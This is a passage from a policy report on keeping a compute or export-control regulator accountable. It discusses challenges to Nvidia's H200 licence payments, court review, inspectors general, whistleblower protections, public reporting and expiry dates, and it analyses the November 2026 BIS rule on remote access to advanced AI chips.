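Nvidia has the clearest injury because it bears the cost. But if it sued and won, the government could refuse the licences, and Nvidia would lose the 75% of sales revenue it would otherwise keep. The Congressional Research Service gives this as a reason why chipmakers might not sue. Nvidia publicly applauded the H200 decision, but it has fought restrictions that would reduce its sales. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren says that the company lobbied successfully against new chip limits in the previous year's defence bill.

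Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei now face a stronger competitor at home. Cloud providers outside China may lose Chinese customers who can buy chips instead of renting them. American AI companies face better-equipped Chinese rivals, and American buyers may pay more for scarce chips. All these harms come from the licences, but Dong connects them to the payments by citing President Trump's remarks, which suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without the money.

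A challenge to the payment is weakest on remedy, because a court could strike down the payment but leave the licences in place, which would not help the plaintiff. The plaintiff would have to show that the government would stop granting licences without the payment.

States are in the opposite position, because the payment itself may harm them. A state usually taxes a share of a company's net income in proportion to its sales there, so a federal charge that reduces Nvidia's income also reduces the state's revenue. Suppose the charge cut Nvidia's income by $1 billion, a state taxed income at 8%, and 10% of the company's sales were in that state. The state would lose

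$1 billion × 0.08 × 0.10 = $8 million.

But the remarks that support the competitors' case weaken the states' case. If the government would not have granted licences without the payment, there would have been no sales to tax, and the arrangement may have increased the state's revenue. A court would have to decide what the government would have done if it could not ask for money, and the competitors and the states need different answers.

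Some of the potential plaintiffs on Dong's list also have practical reasons not to sue. American cloud and AI companies depend on Nvidia for chips and on the administration in many other ways. Huawei would have to ask an American court to protect it from an American competitor.

The suits so far have come from shareholders. Two Nvidia stockholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, seeking company records about the payments, not an order to end them (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). In March an Intel investor sued that company's chief executive, the Commerce Secretary and the Commerce Department over the government's acquisition of a 10% stake in Intel (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*). By early December there was no public report of a court ruling on whether the chip payments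 were lawful.

Members of Congress have begun to investigate. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on 12 November, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal called the arrangement an apparently unconstitutional export tax and asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records. They cannot compel testimony until their party takes control of Congress in January, according to International Business Times UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*. They are also asking whether Nvidia's donations, including $25 million pledged for a White House ballroom, affected the licences. Nvidia says its support is independent of any business interest, and Meeks offered no evidence that the donation was a condition of the licences. Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening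 inquiry* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to give investigators an interview on 17 December.

The buyers were unlikely to object either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, reports that the head of BIS sent Teter draft security conditions for the H200 sales in early 2026. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with several US agencies. Nvidia and its Chinese customers could therefore comment on the conditions before they were final, while American customers and rival chipmakers apparently could not.

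ECRA's fee ban is about as clear as a substantive limit can be, but that has not been enough, because the company that pays wants the licence more than a refund, and the people harmed by the bargain may not have standing to sue. Drafters should therefore ask who would be harmed if officials ignored each limit, and whether that person could sue and would want to.

Several changes would make a fee ban easier to enforce. The statute could void any payment condition but leave the licence valid, so that a company could challenge the condition without losing sales it had already arranged. It could also let the company reclaim the money for, say, six years, by which time the chips would have shipped and the government might have changed. A company that needs another licence every few months would still hesitate to bring a claim, so the statute should also require the regulator to publish all payments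 and let states and competitors sue over them.

### Court review in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a model provider the right to comment before it is fined. For other measures, the Act applies rights from EU product law. The European Commission must state its exact grounds and tell the provider how to appeal. Except in emergencies, it must also give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it takes a measure.

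A provider can then ask the EU courts to annul the decision on the grounds that the Commission lacked the power to make it, violated an essential procedural requirement, misapplied the law or misused its powers. Misuse of powers means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for, which would cover a safety measure meant to punish a critic. Misuse is hard to prove, but the provider does not have to present its complaint as a free speech case.

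The Court of Justice also has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under the AI Act, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A company that appeals a €15 million fine may get a smaller one without showing that the Commission's figure was unreasonable, but it risks a larger one.

| What the court checks | Most US agencies, under the APA | BIS, under ECRA | European Commission, under the AI Act |
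|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes, and the judge interprets the statute | Only for a plain violation of a specific prohibition | Yes |
| Procedure | Yes | Mainly what the Constitution requires | Yes |
| Reasons | Yes, to see whether they are arbitrary | No | Yes |
| Facts | Yes, with some deference | No | Yes, with some deference on technical judgements |
| Penalties | Yes | Yes, under an exception | Yes, and the court can set its own amount |

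Judicial review in the EU can take many years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its position in the processor market. The case went through both levels of the EU courts twice before Intel finally won in October 2024. As a large company, Intel could afford to pay the fine and wait to get it back. A small developer ordered to withdraw a model would need an urgent court order, because an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision. Competitors and users also have difficulty challenging a decision addressed to someone else, because they generally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually.

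### Designing an appeal

The Administrative Conference of the United States wanted the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit alone to hear all challenges to export decisions. That court already handled international trade and technology cases. It would interpret the statute consistently and gain expertise, and exporters would learn quickly whether a rule was valid. In Anthropic's dispute over its designation as a supply-chain risk, by contrast, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive.

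If one court hears every appeal, its mistakes affect everyone, and judges who hear the same agency's lawyers every month may come to see cases as the agency does. An appeals court is also poorly equipped to question witnesses about officials' motives. A sensible compromise would be to send all cases to the Federal Circuit but let it refer disputes about retaliation to a trial judge, who can order officials to produce documents and testify.

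Licensing decisions and appeals need deadlines because a company can fall behind its competitors while it waits. If the leading developers double their training compute every six months, a company that has to stay at its present size for a year will see its compute relative to theirs fall to a quarter of what it was. The statute could give the regulator 60 days to decide on a licence and the court 60 days to rule on an appeal. If the regulator missed its deadline, the law could treat its silence as a refusal, which the company could challenge in court. Treating silence as approval would put more pressure on officials to decide on time, but a backlog could then let chips go to a dangerous buyer.

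The hardest choice is whether to suspend a decision during the appeal. American judges normally require a company to show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests and the public interest favour suspension. A company will struggle to show this when the evidence is secret. Automatic suspension would spare it from having to, but would also let a smuggler export chips that nobody could recover. The law could instead preserve the status quo until the court rules. A developer that already rents 5,000 chips could keep them but not add more, and an exporter without a licence would have to wait. In an emergency, the regulator could cut off existing users at once, but would have to persuade a judge within two days that they posed an imminent danger.

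Export law has long allowed officials to act without notice in an emergency. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States accepted the need for this, but recommended a prompt formal hearing afterwards for any exporter whose licence was suspended for reasons specific to that exporter. It also recommended limiting the suspension, where possible, to the activity that posed the threat. For example, if officials suspected a developer of letting a banned customer use its cluster, they would block that customer's access rather than suspend use of the whole cluster.

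The law should also say who may appeal. A regulator may address an order to a cloud provider that does not want to fight it, so the customer that loses compute needs its own right to sue. Competitors should be able to challenge waivers and payments, because they have the strongest reason to object to them. Some may sue just to delay a rival, which the statute can discourage by keeping the rival's licence in force while the case proceeds. In the United States, the Constitution requires a real injury even when a statute grants a right to sue, so some competitors' cases would still fail.

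The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended disclosing as much secret evidence as national security allows, including to the exporter's lawyer under a court order not to reveal it. If the company appealed within the agency, the Secretary or a delegate would have to read the classified material personally and certify that it supported the refusal. American courts have used security-cleared lawyers in the cases of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, so the method is practical. But the lawyer cannot ask the client about what the file contains, and so might still miss the mistake in the case of the two similarly named buyers. The regulator should therefore also give the company an unclassified summary with enough detail for it to respond, such as the buyer's full name and address.

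### The objection that judges cannot weigh security risks

Judges have good reason to leave it to officials to predict what the Chinese military would do with 10,000 chips. Judges have no special ability to make such forecasts, they see one case at a time, and they cannot retrieve a shipment if they are wrong. Courts already defer to officials on these questions. The Administrative Conference of the United States expected judges to give the Commerce Department great latitude on military and foreign affairs, even with full Administrative Procedure Act review.

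Many disputes do not depend on such a forecast. Judge Contreras did not need military expertise to see that a business award was poor evidence of military control. A judge can also tell whether officials identified the right company, whether they answered its evidence, and whether they charged for a licence. The payments are particularly easy to judge because the court must decide whether the government may charge at all, not how dangerous the H200 is.

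Trade cases suggest that courts can review sensitive decisions without taking over foreign policy. *In re Section 301 Cases* concerned the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. *Administrative Procedure Act* (2023), a Harvard Law Review note, describes the Court of International Trade's 2022 ruling that the APA's foreign affairs exception did not excuse officials from notice and comment. The court told officials to better explain their response to public objections. It left the tariffs in force while they did so, and upheld them the following year.

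A compute statute could provide that when a regulator has reasoned poorly about security, the judge normally returns the decision with a deadline for a better explanation and does not order the regulator to grant the licence. The judge should set aside an illegal fee or a penalty for speech at once, because no better explanation could make it lawful.

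## Watching the regulator: inspectors general, whistleblowers and public reports

A court can correct a regulator only after someone sues, and people are unlikely to sue over surveillance or private deals they don't know about. Such cases become known only if an inspector reads the regulator's files without waiting for a complaint, an employee reports what they saw, or the regulator publishes figures odd enough to prompt questions.

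### What an inspector general can do

Congress created inspectors general in 1978, and the one at the Commerce Department covers BIS. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general has a right to timely access to all the department's records unless a law passed by Congress specifically names inspectors general and restricts their access. An inspector general can therefore read export licence files even though they are secret. The office can also subpoena documents from private companies, so it could compare BIS's account of a licence with the exporter's emails. It can report, recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but it cannot reverse a decision or punish anyone.

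An inspector general reports to the head of the department or the deputy, and no lower official may supervise the work, so the head of BIS has no authority over an audit of BIS. Under the U.S. Code, even the head of the department may not stop an audit. The protection is weaker when officials withhold records. The inspector general must report an unreasonable refusal to the head of the department, but if the head ordered the refusal, this is little help and the remaining option is to tell Congress.

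However, BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its November 2026 rule, so Commerce is only part of the American compute regulator. The Treasury Secretary may stop an inspector general's audit that involves certain sensitive information, including matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security (U.S. Code). The National Security Council, which is part of the White House, has no inspector general. Commerce's inspector general can see what those bodies decided only if they left a record at Commerce. A statute could therefore require the regulator to keep a written copy of every instruction it receives from elsewhere in government about a particular company.

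### What auditors have found at BIS

BIS officers sometimes visit a foreign buyer after a shipment to check that the goods are still there and that the buyer is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) tested whether BIS followed through on these checks. The auditors reviewed all 642 checks BIS had approved for exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, which covered about one export in 14,600. They looked up each check in BIS's case system, compared it with the bureau's deadlines and asked staff why some were still open.

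The auditors found 99 checks that had stayed open for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, on goods worth about $1.75 million. Officers had done most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted the results for closure. BIS guidance required them to do so within 10 days for a good result and five for a bad one, yet half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to put Chinese parties from 13 checks on its watch list. Its managers learned of the problem from the auditors, because the case system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted both recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement had been inadequate, saying these checks are only one part of it.

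This audit concerned a regulator that did too little, not one that abused its powers. But poor records also make abuse harder to find, because they don't show whether an official forgot a check or left it open as a favour.

For an evaluation from the previous year, *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General tested a safeguard against leaks more directly by simulating an attack on BIS's networks. MeriTalk quotes the inspectors' conclusion: "BIS could not detect our attacks until we intentionally acted to trigger alerts." Even then, BIS failed to contain the damage or remove the intruders. A company deciding how much to tell BIS about its data centres would want to know this, and no lawsuit would have revealed it.

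Audits have drawbacks as a safeguard against abuse. The China audit took almost two years from the start of fieldwork to publication. The checks it covered predate the current administration, and BIS blamed "the last administration's weaknesses" in its reply, so the audit doesn't show how freely inspectors can criticise the officials now in charge. At BIS's request, the public version also hides what kinds of goods went unchecked.

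The same method could detect favouritism. Auditors would take every chip licence application decided in a year, match those involving the same chip and similar buyers, and read the files where outcomes differed. Because this doesn't depend on a complaint, it is the best available check on private bargains between officials and companies.

### The dismissals of January 2025

The president may dismiss an inspector general for any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, "detailed and case-specific reasons". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), Ronald Reagan dismissed all 15 inspectors general on taking office in 1981, then renominated five after members of both parties objected. For the next four decades, new presidents left inspectors general in place.

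On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. An email gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. Eight of the 17 sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that the president had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could notify Congress and dismiss them again 30 days later, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She put off a decision on back pay. The case was still open in late July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

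On this reasoning, the notice requirement has almost no force. A president who ignores it still removes the inspector general, a month sooner, and may owe some back pay. Congress loses the month it was meant to have for asking which investigations the dismissal might affect.

Presidents can also replace acting inspectors general, who fill the post while it is vacant. President Biden told Congress in 2024 that he would replace the acting inspector general at Commerce. President Trump has replaced three, including one at the Education Department who had told Congress that officials there were stonewalling an investigation. The order of events doesn't prove that the complaint led to the replacement, but other acting inspectors general will have noticed it.

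Congress could try to allow inspectors general to be dismissed only for good cause. But in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not settle the position of lower-ranking officers, so courts might not uphold this protection for inspectors general.

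According to the same analysis, Congress can still impose procedures, such as a minimum number of members for a commission to act or a supermajority vote. A commission that regulated compute might need a vote from a member of the minority party before it granted a waiver or cut off a single company. If the president dismissed that member, the commission could do neither until someone filled the seat. The drawback is that it also could not act against a real threat during that time.

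A safer course is to give some of the auditing to a body that the president doesn't control. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. ECRA's secrecy clause does not keep licence files from GAO. Under *31 USC 716*, an agency that has withheld records has 20 days to respond to GAO's written request, and GAO can usually sue if the agency still refuses. A statute could require GAO to audit the compute regulator every year. In the EU, the European Parliament elects a comparable official, the European Ombudsman, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss them, at Parliament's request.

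### An advocate inside the agency

Inspectors general usually look for patterns, and may not get to one small company's problem before the company fails. Sastry and colleagues suggested placing consumer advocates within the regulator. The National Taxpayer Advocate has filled this role at the US tax authority for decades, and its office handles more than 200,000 cases a year.

People who suffer serious hardship because of the tax authority can ask the advocate's office for help. The advocate can order the authority to release seized property or to stop a particular action. The head of the authority or the deputy can overrule the order, but must explain why in writing. The advocate also reports to Congress every year, and no official at the tax authority or the Treasury may review the report first. To give the advocate some independence, the law bars anyone who worked at the authority in the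 previous two years from taking the post, and the advocate must agree not to work there for five years after leaving.

An advocate at a compute regulator could delay an order to cut off a small customer for ten days, unless the head of the regulator overruled the delay in writing. The office could be small, since a compute regulator deals with far fewer people than a tax authority. Ten similar complaints about delay would give the inspector general reason to look into them. But the Treasury Secretary appoints the US taxpayer advocate, and a compute regulator that similarly appointed its own advocate might choose someone who never objects.

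Advisory boards are suited to assessing a whole programme. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the government's bulk collection of American phone records. It had access to secret files and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the collection had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Without that access, it could only have discussed the programme in principle. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving too few for it to act as a board.

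### Whistleblowers in government

An employee of the regulator may know about an abuse before any auditor does, especially if officials never wrote down the reason for a decision. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal staff, including those at BIS, from retaliation for revealing what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross waste or "an abuse of authority". It would cover an official who revealed that a licence had been refused because the applicant criticised the president.

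The protection depends on whom the employee tells. It does not cover public disclosure of information that a statute specifically requires to be secret, and ECRA's confidentiality clause probably counts as such a requirement. A BIS employee who gave a licence file to a journalist might therefore be fired and lose a legal challenge to the dismissal. The protection would cover giving the same file to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

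Staff who suffer retaliation can complain to the Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases. The president has recently removed officials on whom both depend. A judge ruled in March 2025 that dismissing the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, was illegal because his mission required independence from the president (Fortune (2025)). Within days, an appeals court let the dismissal take effect, and Dellinger dropped the case. For about half of 2025, the board had too few members to decide appeals.

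A ruling in October 2026 was more encouraging for career staff. The Justice Department had fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of a prominent critic of the president, without giving a reason. It argued that the Constitution gave the president unrestricted power to remove prosecutors. Judge Jesse Furman held that Congress could regulate such removals, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI* (Summers and Lucas, 2026) reports that the department said it would appeal. The whistleblower law also limits whom the government may fire, so a government victory on appeal could weaken that law too, even though Comey was not a whistleblower.

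The 1989 Act does not cover the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. Their staff have separate protections, but must rely mainly on inspectors general and other officials to enforce them, and cannot ask a court to review retaliation in the usual way. Chip controls often depend on secret reports about buyers, so an intelligence analyst might see officials distort a report to justify blacklisting a company. If the analyst reported it and faced retaliation, they would find it harder to challenge than a BIS licensing officer would.

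### Whistleblowers in companies

Whistleblower laws for company staff mostly help the regulator learn about companies. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports.

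In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. This protection has applied in full since August 2026, and the AI Office has had an online channel for reports since November 2025. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it protects people who work for national authorities. Staff of the AI Office come under the EU's employment rules for its own officials, which let them report serious wrongdoing to superiors or to the EU's anti-fraud office.

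Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would give federal protection to employees and contractors of American companies who report security flaws, violations of federal law or serious dangers connected with AI. They could take a complaint to the Labor Department and eventually to court. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

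| Law | Whose staff it protects | Use against an abusive regulator |
|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal agencies, including BIS | Strong on paper, if the employee reports to the right office |
| Separate rules for US intelligence agencies | CIA, National Security Agency and others | Limited, because courts have little role |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Almost none |
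| EU whistleblower directive, under the AI Act | Companies and national authorities | Some, against national authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | AI companies | Little, since it is about the companies' own conduct |

Company staff can witness abuse by officials too. Suppose an official privately asks a cloud provider for the records of a journalist who rents two chips, and the provider agrees in order to stay on good terms. The employee told to send the records may be the only person who objects. SB 53 would not protect that employee, because the request creates no catastrophic risk and the provider may not be a frontier developer. A compute statute should therefore protect anyone at a supplier, developer or contractor who reports an official's unlawful demand. They should be able to report it to the inspector general or a congressional committee, even if the regulator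 has ordered the company to keep it secret.

### A yearly report on one page

Whistleblowers and auditors need some idea of where to look. A short public report tracking the same statistics every year would help, and would let journalists and competitors look as well. The figures below are invented for an imaginary regulator in its second year.

| Item | Invented figure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
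| Companies covered | 14, up from 9 | Growth of the law beyond its first targets |
| Requests for information | 120, of which 31 concerned customers below the threshold | Surveillance of people the law leaves alone |
| Licences granted | 130 to large companies, 30 to small ones | Who benefits |
| Licences refused | 10 to large companies, 30 to small ones | Possible bias against newcomers |
| Waivers | 6, of which 5 went to one group of companies | Favours |
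| Time taken | Half decided within 38 days, but the slowest tenth took over 190 | Delay used as an unofficial refusal |
| Company files shared with other agencies | 18, of which 12 went to the tax authority | Use of the data for a new purpose |
| Payments from applicants | $0 | Extraction, if the figure changes |
| Appeals | 9 decided, of which the regulator lost 4 | Decisions that fail when a judge tests them |

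In this example the regulator refused half of the 60 applications from small companies but only 7% of the 140 from large ones. The gap does not prove bias, because small companies might have filed worse applications or sold to riskier buyers, but it is a reason for the inspector general to read the 30 small-company refusals first. The appeals figure also needs care, because companies tend to appeal when they expect to win, and with nine cases one or two results can change the figure a lot.

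Officials can also make the figures look better without improving their conduct. BIS, for instance, can return an application without deciding it, and a regulator that returned every difficult application would appear to work quickly and refuse almost nobody. The report should therefore count returned applications separately, and the inspector general should check a sample of the figures each year.

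Existing law requires much less disclosure. ECRA requires a yearly report to Congress that covers licence processing times, rule changes, enforcement and the effects of export controls. In 2025 Congress also required a report on applications to export to certain blacklisted buyers, with details of the exporter, the buyer and the decision. That report goes to congressional committees, and ECRA's secrecy clause still protects the details. Neither report has to show how often BIS demanded information about customers, how many company files it shared or how many cases it lost.

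From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish anonymised totals of the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers at AI developers. The public will learn something from these totals about what companies did, but little about whether the state treated them fairly.

The closest model for a compute regulator's public reports is the set of statistics that the US Director of National Intelligence publishes each year on surveillance under foreign intelligence law. The number of foreign targets under the main warrantless programme rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to more than 290,000 in 2024. The report for 2021 revealed that the FBI had searched the collected data for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in a year. By 2023 the figure was about 57,000, partly because the FBI had tightened its rules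 and partly because it had changed how it counted. The totals cannot show whether any particular search was justified, but the high figure gave Congress a reason to question the searches.

### Publishing without exposing companies

Even the totals in a compute regulator's public reports could identify companies. Intelligence agencies have hundreds of thousands of targets, so their totals identify nobody, but when a total covers only 14 companies, a rival may need just a few minutes to work out who was refused a licence. A foreign government could also learn which buyers had attracted attention.

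American internet companies face a similar problem when they report how many national security demands they receive. The law lets them publish the number in ranges, such as 0 to 499. A compute regulator could also use ranges to report its requests for information. It should not use them for waivers, because a range of 0 to 4 would hide a single favour to a friend. A waiver is a benefit, so a company that wants one can reasonably accept that its name and the reasons for the waiver will be public. In the United States, publishing these details would require changing ECRA's secrecy clause.

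The regulator could publish the total number of refusals immediately and the names of the refused companies after two years, when the commercial plans behind their applications matter less. A company that wanted to complain could agree to earlier publication. If officials claim that publishing even the total would endanger security, the inspector general should see the figure and state publicly whether the claim is reasonable.

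Congress can already obtain much of the information that is withheld from the public. ECRA requires BIS to give licence information to a relevant committee if its chair or senior minority member asks. The full committee can then release confidential information if it decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The minority member's right to ask is valuable because the majority often belongs to the president's party. But the minority member has few ways to enforce that right if BIS ignores a request, so the statute should set a deadline for BIS to answer and require the yearly report to list every late answer.

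### Powers that expire

A legislature can ignore a report indefinitely. An expiry date on the regulator's powers is meant to force a decision, but it can fail if the president can keep the controls in force without the legislature. The export law before ECRA had an expiry date. When that law lapsed in 2001, the president kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency, as had happened in 1990. Presidents renewed the emergency every year until 2018, when Congress passed ECRA, which has no expiry date.

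Renewing emergency powers can become routine. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Neither chamber held such a vote until 2019. Presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, even though the hostage crisis that prompted it ended long ago.

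The history of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, is more mixed. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two. One of those two was the basis for the bulk collection of phone records. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed the programme, and the oversight board's report followed. When the power came up for renewal in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then ended bulk collection. In March 2020 Congress failed to renew what remained of the power.

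The 2015 deadline mattered because lawmakers had learned something new about how officials used the power. They had approved earlier renewals when they knew less. Expiry dates therefore work better when combined with public reports. A compute statute could set the expiry date six months after a GAO audit and bar renewal until GAO had published the audit. Each major power should have its own vote, so that lawmakers can keep reporting duties while dropping remote shutdown. A five-year term would give the regulator time to build a record, and many of the lawmakers who granted the power would still be in office when it expired.

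Companies could exploit the deadline, as they could an expiring threshold, and smugglers would gain if export licensing lapsed overnight. The statute could reduce this danger by keeping existing orders in force for six months after the deadline while barring new ones. It would also have to prohibit the executive from recreating an expired power under emergency law.

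## Testing a real rule: the US controls of November 2026 on rented computing power

ECRA has no expiry date, so BIS's newest control on compute will last until BIS or Congress changes it. The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets Chinese companies that are barred from buying the best American AI chips but have been renting them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for these chips fell in China while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, as companies built data centres in those countries to serve Chinese customers.

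According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS fears that rented compute could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure and upset the military balance. Even if these concerns are valid, it is a separate question whether anyone outside BIS can predict, check or correct how it applies the rule.

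### What the rule requires

A supplier needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it.

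BIS also counts compute that a data centre provides "for" a covered company. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, this includes compute used by a customer from any other country that trains models for a covered company or supplies models to one. Dividing the chips among several buildings does not lower the total, because BIS adds up "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only link is digital.

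The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks on the customers who rent its chips, including whether persons in the listed countries own or control any of those customers, and be able to pass this information on to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

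These duties continue after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Poland buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the Polish operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships without a licence must notify the recipient of the licence requirement, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the rule has no exception for products with only a small share of American parts, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing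 Power* (2026).

A separate licence requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. These must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any other end users, the product and its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

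Data centres need no licence for compute that they provide only for a "commercial recommender system". This is software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content, as shopping sites and social networks do. Systems that generate new text, images or video do not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the preamble contradicts the exemption in the rule's text by allowing operators to continue serving these systems for only 90 days before they need a licence.

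Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold also have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to an operator that applies but does not get a licence by the deadline.

### How much compute the threshold allows

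An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. Dividing the threshold by 16, the bit length, gives the chips' combined speed on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

If the chips reach 40% of that speed in training, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then take

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days.

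The table compares this with the Diffusion Rule, which exempted small orders. Training on 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the times.

| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: 12,000,000 TPP | About 760 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule's exemption: 26,900,000 TPP | About 1,700 | 172 days | 4.7 years |

The Diffusion Rule let a buyer import 26,900,000 TPP each calendar year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The new threshold is less than half as large and does not reset each year, but it counts only the compute that covered companies can use. A data centre with 50,000 chips and no such customers is therefore far below it.

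At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $16.6 million. The chips draw about one megawatt, based on Sastry and colleagues' power figures, while BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A customer of this size could adapt existing models or serve many users, but could not train a frontier model in any useful time. The rule therefore covers mid-sized Chinese technology companies as well as the leading laboratories.

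BIS has a good reason to set the threshold low, because a laboratory can rent from several providers that don't know about each other. Five unconnected data centres could each rent it 750 H100s and stay below the threshold, while the laboratory could use 3,750 in total. A higher threshold would make such splitting easier.

The threshold applies to the number of chips a customer can access at once, regardless of how long it uses them. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, though it performs about 3.4 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation. One that keeps 700 H100s busy for five years stays below it, though it performs about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the estimate for training GPT-4.

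### Whether a company can tell that it is covered

Chips are easy to count, and the threshold exempts students and small firms. It is less clear whose compute the operator should add up. The rule refers to access for "companies", so ten unrelated Chinese start-ups that each rent 80 H100s in one data centre might exceed the threshold together. But Katten advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group, which suggests a separate count for each. The operator would need a licence to serve these ten start-ups only if their compute is counted together.

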